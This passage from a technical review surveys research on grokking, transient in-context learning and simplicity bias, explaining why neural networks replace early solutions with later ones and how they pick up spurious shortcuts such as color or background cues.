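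Grokking goes the other way. The memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data, but the generalizing one, which comes later, is simpler. When losses are equal, the formula favors the simpler solution at every n, so it doesn't explain why the memorizing circuit comes first. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the smaller terms left out of the formula might explain moves toward simplicity. Circuit efficiency therefore currently covers the move from memorized examples to a more efficient rule, while the free energy formula covers the move from a simple approximation to a more complicated but more accurate solution.

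Given enough examples, the late solution favored by the formula is the one that best predicts the process that produced them. This is a reason to trust late concepts more if that process is exactly what a person cares about. But if the training examples come from a narrow part of what the person cares about, the late solution may be wrong elsewhere, and the simple approximation it replaced may have been better there.

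Simplicity does not guarantee truth either. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) studied a related property, flatness. A solution is flat when small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In transformers learning modular arithmetic, the solution flattened sharply just as the network began to generalize. Pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization, even in image classifiers that don't normally grok. But Han and colleagues stress that flatness helps only if the features represent the test data as well as the training data. A solution can be perfectly flat without meeting this condition, and the network will then get new examples wrong.

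### Starting with random features

Several other theories don't depend on weight decay, and some of the evidence for them counts directly against theories based on the size of the weights. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network still grokked, while the total size of its weights increased.

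One explanation is that some networks start out learning lazily. If a network's output is very sensitive to its weights, tiny changes to them are enough to fit the training data. These changes leave the network's features almost exactly as the random starting weights made them, so training only alters how the network combines those features. This is like fitting a curve by adding up fixed shapes in different amounts. If training continues, the features themselves may begin to change, which researchers call rich learning. The network can then find a solution that its original features couldn't express well.

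Kumar and colleagues calculated how many examples a network needs to learn a task in which the answer is half the square of one hidden combination of the inputs. The number grows with the square of the number of inputs for a "lazy" network, which keeps its initial features, but only in proportion to the number of inputs for a "rich" network, which learns new ones. With 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, the lazy network needs about 10,000 examples and the rich one about 100. A training set of 1,000 would therefore be large enough for the rich network to generalize but too small for the lazy one. Grokking occurs at these intermediate sizes, when a network starts out lazy and only later learns features.

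A single multiplier on the network's output controlled how lazy the network was. Raising it lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Adjusting the same multiplier made grokking gradually vanish in the kind of one-layer transformer whose rotation algorithm Nanda and colleagues had worked out. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered linear models first, describes grokking as a special case of a badly chosen starting point. It lists several ways to avoid the delay, including smaller starting weights and larger target values.

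This theory gives a clear reason to distrust the early solution, which is built on the network's random initial features. But it weakens the comparison with abandoned scientific theories, because the network hadn't yet formed any concept of its own that later training could refute. When the random features happen to suit the task, the early solution also generalizes. Kumar and colleagues found that a poor match between the initial features and the task was one of the conditions for grokking.

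### When the later solution is worse

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that a sharp switch of this kind occurs in a broad class of networks with very large starting weights and a little weight decay. Many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and training favors those built from the initial features at first, then those with small weights.

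The time of the switch depends on how long weight decay takes to shrink the starting weights. If they begin at α times a standard size and weight decay has strength λ, they shrink as α·e^(−λt), where t is training time. They reach the standard size at t = (log α)/λ, which is about when the switch happens. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, that is roughly 4,600 units of time. Halving λ doubles this time, and raising α from 100 to 10,000 also only doubles it.

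In one test, the network had to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5 percent of its entries. The early bias led it to reproduce the known entries and fill in zero everywhere else. It fit the known entries in about 10 steps but took about a million to recover the rest.

In that test the late solution was much better than the early one, but Lyu and colleagues also built a case in which it was much worse. They used a simple network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. For this network, the early bias spreads the weight over many inputs, and the late bias concentrates it on a few. When only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the answer, the network grokked, and test accuracy rose to 100 percent. The researchers then generated two groups of points separated by a wide gap along a direction that drew on many inputs. This time the network fitted its 32 training examples and reached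 100 percent test accuracy early. After much more training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent, no better than chance, which the researchers call misgrokking.

Misgrokking is stronger evidence than ungrokking against the view that early concepts deserve less trust, because the network replaces its early solution with a worse one even though the training set stays the same. The scale of the initial weights and the weight decay determine when the switch happens, and neither contains any information about the task. Whether the switch helps depends on how well the early and late biases fit the data. For example, a bias toward using few inputs works well when few inputs matter. The misgrokking example is artificial and can't show how often useful early solutions are lost in practice, but it rules out any general law that later solutions are better.

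### Rounding errors and growing scores

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes the delay in grokking to a way of lowering the loss without changing the network's answers. Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up all its scores by the same factor lowers the loss further. The researchers found that changes of this kind, usually through growth in the weights, soon dominated training, so little of each update went toward finding a better solution.

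Eventually the growth can stop learning altogether. To compute the loss, a program takes the exponential of each score, which is always positive, and adds up the results. If a wrong answer's score is 17 below the right one's, it counts as about 0.00000004 on a scale where the right answer counts as 1. Computers commonly store numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision adding something so small to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once rounding has erased all the wrong answers, the computed loss is zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's score up or down.

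Prieto and colleagues tested this by changing only the arithmetic. Using 64-bit calculations delayed when learning stopped and allowed test accuracy to rise further. They also replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks trained on 40 percent of the sums modulo 113 had previously stayed at chance without weight decay, but with this change they grokked while their weights grew substantially. Grokking therefore does not require shrinking weights, even if the two often occur together.

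The researchers then removed the part of each update that lengthens or shortens the weights in their current direction. With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, without a memorizing phase first. Writing each input number as a random string of 14 binary digits, instead of as a separate symbol, also removed the delay, so training and test accuracy rose together.

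On this account, weight decay helps by countering the useless growth, without favoring the truth or directly favoring the rule. The account may be closer to circuit efficiency than it looks. If the weights can change direction but not grow, the loss can fall only when the network gets better scores from weights of about the same total size, which is nearly what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. The two accounts disagree mostly about what causes the delay. Prieto and colleagues' experiments are the strongest challenge to judging a concept by its age, because changing the update rule made a solution that normally arrives late arrive early, even though the arithmetic was the same.

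### Waiting for a lucky push

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes an explanation, borrowed from physics, that does not require a memorizing circuit. A network can get stuck in a state that is better than anything close by but worse than a solution further away. Training usually estimates each update from a small random batch of examples, so the updates contain some noise. Most of the time the noise is too weak to free the network, but occasionally it pushes the network through the worse states in between to the better solution.

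They tested this on three-layer linear networks with 170 weights and two features to learn. From an ordinary random start, a network learned both features in about 10 epochs. A network deliberately started in a state where it had learned only one feature stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the other. Higher learning rates shortened the wait, closely matching the formula physicists use for particles escaping over a barrier. With only 25 training examples, a network starting from the one-feature state showed a long-lasting gap between training and test error, which closed suddenly after about 1,500 epochs. A linear network of this kind can't memorize noisy examples, so there were no memorized answers for the second feature to replace.

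The early concept in this experiment was correct, and the network kept it. The network first learned the stronger of two real features and later added the weaker one. An observer who saw only the late drop in test error might wrongly assume that training had replaced the early concept.

This probably doesn't explain grokking in general. The linear networks stalled because the researchers started them in a trap, which networks with ordinary random starts avoided. Noise from small batches also can't cause every case, since Lyu and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues saw grokking even when they used the whole training set for each update. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that "grokking" may refer to several processes that look alike from the outside.

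### How much the settings matter

The theories disagree about causes, but it is possible to measure how strongly each setting affects the timing. Kataria did this by varying the amount of training data, the width of the network, the strength of weight decay and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Of the 384 configurations, 28 broke down during training, and 297 of the other 356 generalized within 150,000 steps. A formula fitted to those 297 runs gives

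time to generalize ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × learning rate^(−0.50) × weight decay^(−0.64)

Doubling the learning rate therefore makes the network generalize about 1.4 times sooner, and doubling weight decay about 1.6 times sooner, both much less than the gain from doubling the data. But the experiment varied the data only from 30 to 97 percent of the table, and varied the learning rate and weight decay each by a factor of 30. Over those ranges, by the same formula, data changes the timing about 11-fold, and the two training settings together change it about 48-fold. Unlike a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay, though, more data gives the network more evidence about the rule.

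These figures are rough. The formula explains about 73 percent of the variation between runs, the networks were small, and nearly every configuration was run only once. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five random starts each. The paper's text gives 18 percent as the largest variation between repeats, but its table lists one configuration at 68 percent.

Kataria also reports a sharp boundary in weight decay. Nearly all networks generalized at 1 or more, while fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1. He conjectures that below the boundary the memorizing solution is stable, so more training wouldn't dislodge it. This conflicts with the circuit efficiency theory, which holds that weight decay affects how fast the rule replaces memorization but not whether it does. Ungrokking supports the circuit efficiency theory. Kataria's conjecture is hard to judge because training stopped at 150,000 steps.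 By his formula, a network with weight decay of 0.1 needs more than four times as long as one with weight decay of 1, so some of the networks that failed might have generalized with more training. The same may be true of the networks adding modulo 53 that generalized only when Nanda and colleagues increased weight decay. Longer runs at low weight decay would help test the conjecture.

The role of weight size is also unclear. Kataria tracked it in 20 runs. In all 14 with a real delay before generalization, the weights were smaller when the network generalized than when it had finished memorizing, typically by more than half. But all of Kataria's networks used weight decay, which would shrink the weights even if smaller weights didn't cause the network to generalize. Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues saw networks grok while their weights grew. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About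 Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that weight size and grokking often go together but that the causal relationship remains unclear.

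## Experiments in which the general solution comes first and is lost

In grokking, a network memorizes first and generalizes later. Several groups have trained transformers that do the reverse, learning a method that works on new problems and then dropping it for one that works only on the kinds of problems in their training data. Carroll and colleagues studied an unusually clear case. Both solutions have exact formulas, so researchers can check at any point in training which one a network's answers resemble more.

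### Regression on a fixed set of tasks

Each input to their transformers was a statistics exercise with 16 pairs of x and y. Each x was a list of eight random numbers. To get y, a program multiplied each number by its own coefficient, summed the results, and added noise. The eight coefficients, which the researchers call a task, stayed the same within an exercise. The network had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. It was not given the coefficients, so it had to estimate them from those pairs, which is a form of in-context learning.

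Before training, the researchers drew M tasks at random, and every exercise used one of them. They trained networks with values of M from 1 to 32,768, and one network that received a new task for each exercise.

There are two good ways to do these exercises. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, looks for the coefficients that best fit the pairs so far, with a slight pull toward zero to limit the effect of noise. It ignores the list of tasks, so it works equally well on new ones. The other method, which can be called the known-tasks estimator, assumes that the exercise comes from one of the M tasks. It weights each task by how well it fits the pairs so far and takes the average. With only one coefficient, t, the formulas are

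ridge estimate = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

known-tasks estimate = Σwₘtₘ / Σwₘ, where wₘ = exp(−Σ(y − tₘx)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.125 in these experiments. Suppose there are two known tasks, with coefficients 1 and 2, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 1.6. Ridge estimates 1.42 and the known-tasks estimator 1.69. After ten such pairs, ridge gives 1.58 and the known-tasks estimator 2.00. If the exercise comes from a new task with a coefficient of 1.6, ridge is nearly right and the known-tasks estimator has converged to the wrong answer. But if 1 and 2 are the only possible coefficients, 2 is by far the better estimate.

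Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the known-tasks estimator. Those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended somewhere between. The number of tasks also affected the path they took. With only a few tasks, the networks went straight to the known-tasks estimator. With 16 to 128, their error on new tasks first fell toward ridge's level and then rose again. These networks could handle unseen tasks for a while, but lost that ability with more training on the same tasks.

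The researchers also recorded every network's predictions on one shared set of exercises and plotted how they changed during training. As M rose toward the threshold, the paths bent further toward ridge before turning back. The two-dimensional plot captures only 27.5 percent of the variation, but one of its axes lined up with the difference between the two methods, even though the researchers left both formulas out of the analysis that produced it.

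### Why the drift starts and why it stops

Carroll and colleagues attribute the temporary move toward ridge to a tradeoff between loss and complexity, in which training replaces a simple solution with a more accurate one. Ridge is equally complex for any number of tasks, M, while the known-tasks estimator has to store every task. The known-tasks estimator's advantage in accuracy also shrinks as M grows, because a large enough collection of random tasks is hard to distinguish from all possible tasks. With few tasks, the known-tasks estimator should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so a network should learn it directly. With an intermediate number, it should be more accurate but more complex, so ridge should come first.

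The measurements mostly fit. The gap in loss shrank as M grew. The local learning coefficient (LLC), their measure of complexity, rose with M in networks that ended at the known-tasks estimator, and it passed the value for ridge at about the number of tasks where the detour began to appear. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, even though storing 128 tasks should require more complexity than storing 32. The researchers suspect that those networks had only partly reached the known-tasks estimator. They also measured the LLC only in fully trained networks, so their value for ridge comes from networks trained on so many tasks that they stayed at ridge. Nobody has measured the tradeoff in a network that was passing through ridge on its way to the known-tasks estimator.

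The theory also predicts more turnover than Carroll and colleagues found. For any finite number of tasks M, the known-tasks estimator has a lower loss than ridge, so it should eventually replace ridge. With 362 or more tasks, it never did. The networks may have been too small to store so many tasks, needed more training, or lost some of their ability to change. Ordinary training may also differ here from the Bayesian inference that the theory describes. Carroll and colleagues looked into this but did not determine the cause.

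### From reading the context to remembering the answer

Singh and colleagues (2023) first reported a loss of this kind. Their transformers could label an item by in-context learning, using labeled examples in the input, or by in-weights learning, recalling a label stored during training. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, the networks gradually shifted from using the examples to recalling stored labels, and lost the ability to handle new pairings of items and labels. Singh's team called this transient in-context learning.

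Penalizing large weights during training also affected which ability survived. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) reports that Singh's team found this penalty made in-context learning last longer, but in-weights learning then faded instead.

Carroll and colleagues describe two proposed explanations for the shift. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that for a rare category, relying on examples in the input is at first more accurate than relying on memory, but memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen the category often enough. In the model of Nguyen and Reddy (2024), networks learn in-context learning faster, and a penalty on the circuit that performs it can later cause it to fade. In both accounts, in-context learning can fade even though the examples in the input remain just as reliable.

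Anand and colleagues found a similar decline in saved checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, a family of language models that learn from ordinary text by filling in missing words. A model can tell nouns from adjectives by remembering that "dog" is a noun, or by inferring it from the sentence, as people do when they read "the gluck is wug." To separate the two methods, the researchers took sentences of the form "The dog is happy" and replaced the noun and the adjective with random codes that the model had never encountered. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for real words, to test whether the activations still distinguished the two positions.

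The probe's accuracy on random codes rose early in training, then fell to chance by the end. The models also came to rely more on memory for real words. In scrambled sentences such as "The happy is dog," the activations at first reflected a word's position and later its usual role. Activations that include context lost nearly all their advantage over the stored codes for single words, and they lost it sooner for common words than for rare ones.

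A probe trained on real words might fail on random codes for reasons unrelated to how the model works. A smaller experiment by Anand and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring the network's own answers. They trained a network on an artificial language in which 10 percent of the words could be either nouns or adjectives. Relying on context could give perfect accuracy, while relying on memory could give at most 95 percent. The network still learned to handle unknown words early and then lost that ability, no matter how the researchers varied word frequencies. In most versions it kept using context for words it knew, so it had lost the ability to use context without any help from a word's stored code.

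The researchers prevented this loss by repeatedly resetting the stored codes during training. The network couldn't come to depend on the codes, so it kept its ability to handle unknown words. When the researchers stopped the resets partway through, they could get a network that used memory for common words and context for rare ones. All these runs used the same vocabulary and grammar.

### Circuits that compete and share parts

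None of these experiments shows what happens to the circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits in a task simple enough to allow it. They used sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A chain with ten symbols can be written as a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. The researchers generated K tables, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from those tables, and tested the models on sequences from new tables.

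Almost every network started by counting how often each symbol had occurred so far and predicting the next one from those counts. This works moderately well on any chain, old or new. A better general method is to look at what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. A network can also memorize the K tables, work out which one produced the sequence, and predict from it.

With fewer than about 94 tables, the networks went from simple counting to memorizing and never learned the better general method. With more tables, they learned it abruptly. If the number of tables was below an upper limit, which the researchers put at about 7,000, the networks later lost the general method and memorized instead. Above that limit, they seem to keep it.

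The general method uses an induction head, a circuit that spans both attention layers. The first layer attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it. The second layer uses those records to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages the symbols that followed them. The memorizing circuit starts with the same records, but it turns each pair of neighboring symbols into a code, averages the codes over the whole sequence, and uses the result to identify the table. When Gibson and colleagues took this average from a sequence generated by one table and inserted it into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted the next symbol using the first table, which is good evidence that the network uses the average.

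The general and memorizing solutions compete, but they share the first attention layer. When a network drops the general solution, this layer continues to record neighboring pairs, while the second layer stops matching symbols and starts averaging. A researcher would have to examine both layers to see that only part of the general solution was replaced.

According to the researchers, a small early lead can decide which circuit wins, even if the other would eventually have been better. The circuit that currently predicts better has more influence on the output, so training improves it more. They trained 64 networks on the same 94 tables from different random starts. Some found the general method early and others hadn't found it after 50,000 steps, with few in between. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the number of tables a network needed to find the general method.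 Telling the network which table it was looking at, which makes memorizing easier, raised that number about tenfold.

Capacity seems to explain the upper limit. When the researchers built a stripped-down version of the memorizing circuit and removed one hidden layer from the part that turns the average into a prediction, the number of tables at which memorizing stopped helping fell by a factor of ten. This supports the first explanation Carroll and colleagues considered for why networks with many tasks stay at ridge, that they are too small to store the tasks. But the task here differs from theirs, and the figure of 7,000 was extrapolated from how the time to memorize grew with K, because nobody can train a network forever to see whether it eventually memorizes. A second estimation method gave about 5,000.

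### Whether the early solution is the general rule at all

Most explanations of transience, including Gibson and colleagues', involve two circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in the regression exercises the network may learn only one solution, in stages. The apparent general rule would then be an unfinished version of the memorizing solution.

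They began with kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and so can't form new features or circuits. When trained on exercises from a limited number of tasks, it also did well on new tasks at first, and their theory predicts that it memorizes the training tasks given enough data. They could train a network with fixed random features for longer, and it went through both phases. The phases come in this order because such methods are known to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones. The methods first learn the average of the training tasks, then a rough estimate of the coefficients, and then more complicated terms that pull the estimate toward the nearest training task.

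With one coefficient and x values of typical size 1, ridge divides Σxy by Σx² plus a small amount for noise, while the rough estimate divides it by the number of pairs plus 2, whatever the x values are. If the true coefficient is 1.6, there is no noise, and the x values are 1 and 2, then Σxy is 8. Ridge divides by 5.125 and gets 1.56, while the rough estimate divides by 4 and gets 2. If both x values are 1, ridge gets 1.51 and the rough estimate gets 0.8. With many pairs, Σx² is close to its expected value and the two methods agree.

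The rough version works on new tasks because it uses no list of old ones, but it doesn't carry out regression. On average, its estimates are L/(L + d + 1) times the true coefficients, where L is the number of pairs and d the number of coefficients. That fraction is 64 percent with 16 pairs and eight coefficients, and 96 percent with 96 pairs and three.

Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts that there should be little to memorize if the collection of tasks hardly differs from a bell curve, because the terms that come later depend on that difference. They chose four tasks with three coefficients each so that the average and spread matched those of a bell curve. A network with fixed random features, trained on those four tasks, learned to handle new ones almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion examples.

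They then tested 12-layer transformers, which can learn new features. Each transformer trained on 256 tasks with the same average and spread, but the researchers varied the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. All the transformers first approached ridge. Those trained on ordinary random tasks memorized earliest, those with the extra kurtosis cut to 30 percent memorized later, and those with no extra kurtosis kept generalizing throughout. This complicates Carroll and colleagues' finding, since M may matter mainly because a larger random sample looks more like a bell curve.

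The transformer experiment supports Turnbull and Simon's account of when memorizing begins, but it doesn't show that transformers use the rough version while they are generalizing. Carroll and colleagues can't settle this either, since they compared their networks' predictions with the formulas and didn't examine the networks' internal workings. One could test this by giving a transformer at its most general stage a few pairs with unusually large or small x values, where ridge and the rough version disagree.

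The evidence from the Markov-chain task is mixed. The simple counting at the start is a crude approximation that happens to work on any chain. But the induction head appears suddenly, uses the second attention layer differently from the memorizing circuit, and computes what the best general method requires, so it can't be an unfinished memorizing circuit. Gibson and colleagues also restricted the second layer of some transformers to averaging, which rules out an induction head. These networks still went through the same phases if they were wide enough. The stripped-down version of the memorizing circuit also made predictions that worked on new chains when it was trained on enough tables. So a circuit of the memorizing type can generalize too, and good answers on new problems don't show which type of circuit produced them.

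An early solution can thus generalize even if the network hasn't represented the general rule. This weakens the case for trusting early concepts, since they may only approximate the rule. It also weakens the case for worrying that training replaces early solutions, because if the later solution only adds terms to the earlier one, the earlier one is still there.

### A grokked network that loses its accuracy

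In the experiments so far, networks gave up a general method for one that predicted their training data better. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, report that a network can also get worse on new data without getting better on its training data, which they call anti-grokking. They trained a network with three layers of weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from weights eight times the usual size and using no weight decay. It got nearly all the training images right within 100,000 steps and did best on new images at around a million. Grokking experiments usually end about there, but Prakash and Martin continued to ten million steps. Accuracy on new images fell to about 50 percent, while accuracy on the training images stayed perfect.

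This most resembles misgrokking, in which a network trained on unchanged data also ends up worse. It is not ungrokking, because the training set never shrank. It also can't be the rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues identified, because the network used 64-bit arithmetic and a squared-error loss, which doesn't involve exponentials.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, repeated the experiment with variations and added a transformer learning addition modulo 113:

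| Experiment | Accuracy on new examples, grokked | Accuracy on new examples, late |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, starting weights 4 times usual size | 89% | 62% |
| Modular addition | 97% | 68% |

The figures are averages over each phase of training. The paper's abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance, but guessing would give 10 percent on digits and less than 1 percent on modular addition. The paper doesn't state the number of steps or the weight decay for modular addition. On digits, a small amount of weight decay nearly prevented the collapse, and accuracy slipped a little from its peak and then stayed level for a long time.

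Prakash and Martin examine the weights to detect the collapse without test data. They randomly shuffle the entries in the table of weights between two layers. The shuffled table should look like noise, so its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in particular directions, should fall within a known range. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights' arrangement but keeps their sizes, so an eigenvalue far outside that range suggests that a few weights have become abnormally large. The researchers call these outliers correlation traps. They found none before the collapse. Afterward, they found about seven in the first layer of the digit network and an average of about five in each part of the transformer. One weight in the digit network had reached −14.78.

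Their other measure, alpha, describes the distribution of the largest eigenvalues of the unshuffled weights, with 2 as the supposed ideal. In 2025 they presented it as the main diagnostic, because alpha fell below 2 when the digit network collapsed. In modular addition, alpha instead rose from 2.0 at the peak to 3.9 after the collapse. The 2026 paper treats alpha as secondary and relies on the traps. The digit network with weight decay also developed traps, though fewer, and it barely got worse. Traps may therefore indicate a problem in the weights, but not how serious it is.

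In the digit network, the new weights seem to encode particular images. The direction the first layer responded to most strongly looked like noise before grokking, a smooth ring at the peak, and an 8 by the end. Prakash and Martin interpret this as memorization of individual examples.

Modular addition is more informative because the right algorithm is known. The network used three frequencies, 6, 16 and 49, which were still the strongest after the collapse. But their share of the signal in the codes for the input numbers, which had risen from about 28 percent before grokking to 89 percent at the peak, fell to 12 percent. The network's scores, averaged over all sums, still followed the same three waves and were still highest for the right answer. It looks as if the algorithm survived and something else drowned it out, much as the memorizing circuit may do before grokking. However, an average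 can hide differences between individual sums. Keeping only the key frequencies in the scores, as Nanda and colleagues did, would be a better test. If accuracy recovered, the network would have kept the correct concept even as its answers got worse.

The same two researchers wrote both reports, and Martin wrote the software that measures alpha and counts the traps. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on that software, so another group could check it by running a standard grokking experiment ten times longer than usual. The explanation is less certain, because a few enormous weights after millions of steps without weight decay could be a fault in the optimization. If so, we would learn little from the collapse about how networks replace one concept with another.

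### When memorizing is the right answer

The anti-grokking network can fairly be described as having learned a correct solution and lost it, though this description does not fit all the networks in these experiments. Late in training, it still got its training examples right, as it had earlier, but it did much worse on other examples of the same kind.

The regression networks are different. When the exercises come from M fixed tasks, no method has a lower expected error on them than the known-tasks estimator. The limit of M tasks is also a property of the data's source, not of the particular exercises the network saw. Two random processes produced the data. The first drew M tasks from a bell curve, once, before training, and the second picked a task from that list for every exercise. Ridge matches the first process, and the known-tasks estimator matches the second. A network with 128 tasks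 had 128 draws from the first process to learn from and vastly more from the second.

The late, memorizing solution is a problem only for someone who plans to use the network on new tasks. Memorizing also has advantages. In the Markov-chain task, the network can recognize a known table from a shorter sequence than it needs to estimate an unknown one. A language model that has memorized "dog" as a noun will nearly always be right. Memorizing false labels would be different, because the network would have learned something untrue about its subject.

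Networks trained on 362 or more tasks kept the general method, ridge, even though another solution would have done better on the training data. If Gibson and colleagues are right about capacity, these networks kept ridge because they were too small to implement the other solution, and a larger network trained on the same tasks might have lost ridge.

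## Experiments with planted shortcuts and false labels

The regression networks trained on accurate data, so even the answers they memorized were true. Other researchers plant something misleading in the training data and observe whether a network learns it before or after the real pattern. Some plant a shortcut feature, which predicts the label during training but fails when conditions change. Others give some of the examples false labels. Networks learn a harmful shortcut before the real pattern, but they learn the real pattern before the false labels.

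### Digits with matching colors

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) colored a standard collection of handwritten digits so that each digit had its own color in 99 percent of the training pictures. Almost every 3 might be green, for example. A network trained to name the digit could learn its shape or just its color. In the test pictures, every digit appeared equally often in every color, so color no longer helped. The network named 50 percent of those digits correctly, compared with 96 percent for a network trained on pictures in which color and digit were unrelated.

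The researchers then swapped the roles and trained a network to name the color. Shape now predicted color as reliably as color had predicted the digit, but the network still got 99.97 percent right. They found the same asymmetry in photographs where each type of object usually came with its own kind of distortion. Accuracy at naming the object fell from 80 to 23 percent, while accuracy at naming the distortion stayed at 98 percent. They concluded that a misleading cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real one.

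They also tracked the loss during training. On pictures whose color matched the digit, it quickly fell to almost zero. On the few conflicting pictures, it first rose, which means the network was becoming more confident in wrong answers. It began to fall only after the network had nearly mastered the matching pictures. In the swapped task, the loss curves for the two kinds of pictures were almost indistinguishable.

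The network probably made this late improvement on the conflicting pictures by memorizing many of them while keeping the color rule. If shape had replaced color, the trained network should also have done well on new conflicting pictures, but it got only 45 percent of them right.

### Ignoring better features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data with features of known difficulty. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to identify its class. One number was positive for the first class and negative for the second, so a single threshold separates the classes. The other 49 followed a harder pattern that requires four thresholds, because the possible values of each number fell into five bands that alternated between the classes.

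The researchers tested which features a trained network relied on by shuffling the values of some features among the examples, which breaks their connection to the label. Shuffling all 49 harder features did not change the networks' answers, but shuffling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. The same happened with 249 harder features, even though the networks learned the harder features perfectly when the simple one was missing.

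They found the same with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another test, the simple feature gave the right answer only 95 percent of the time, while each of the harder ones, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored 94 to 95 percent on new examples. They scored between 98 and nearly 100 percent on the training examples, so they seem to have memorized most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a harder rule that had none. Under the circuit efficiency theory, a rule without exceptions has an advantage, but only once training has started to build it. For a simplified version of the task,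 Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the harder feature barely move from their random starting values.

The experiment measured what finished networks relied on, so it doesn't directly show what they learned first. The simple feature also correctly predicted the labels of new examples from the same source, so it would become a shortcut only if it stopped predicting labels in data from a later source. The result depends on artificial data in which the features are easy to separate. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write that researchers use such data because there is no general definition of a feature. They propose a definition and prove that networks with one hidden layer have simplicity bias.

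### Learning from early mistakes

If networks learn harmful shortcuts first, their early mistakes should reveal which examples contradict the shortcut. Nam and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It trains two networks at once. The first uses a modified loss that emphasizes the examples it already gets right, which exaggerates its early preferences. The second gives each example a weight that depends on how much trouble the first network has with it:

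weight = first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

If a picture's color conflicts with its digit, the first network might give the correct digit a probability of 5 percent and the second might give it 50 percent. Their losses are then 3.0 and 0.69, so the picture's weight is 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.69) = 0.81. For a picture whose color matches its digit, with probabilities of 99 and 90 percent, the weight is only 0.09. The second network therefore learns mostly from pictures in which color gives the wrong answer. When 99.5 percent of the training pictures had matching colors, this weighting raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 35 to 63 percent.

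In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler method. They train an ordinary network for a limited time, list the training examples it gets wrong, and train a new network on data in which those examples appear many times. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, usually waterbirds onto water and landbirds onto land. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2 percent of the training pictures but 19 percent of the list of errors. Retraining raised accuracy on this group from 73 to 87 percent, while average accuracy fell from 97 to 93 percent. When the task was to classify celebrities' hair color, accuracy on blond men, who were rare in the data, rose from 47 to 81 percent.

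How well the method works depends on how long the first network trains. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked best. A network that trains too long can also fit the exceptions, which leaves few errors to list.

Early errors are also an imperfect guide to the shortcut. By the researchers' figures, about half the errors on the list were waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. The researchers suspect the first network got these wrong because waterbirds were uncommon overall in the training data.

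The method treats early patterns as suspect, but to do this well it also needs someone who knows which correlation is misleading. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose settings such as the stopping time by checking accuracy on the worst-performing group, using a smaller set of pictures with both bird and background labeled. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell from 87 to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 81 to 41 percent on hair color.

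### Present but outvoted

A network that classifies birds by the background might still have learned to recognize the birds themselves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture showed a bird against a matching background. On mismatched pictures, the network's accuracy was 38 percent in the worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network correctly classified at least 94 percent of each kind of bird. A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5 percent.

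The network's scores were close to the sum of the scores it would have given the bird and the background separately. It used both features, and the background often outweighed the bird.

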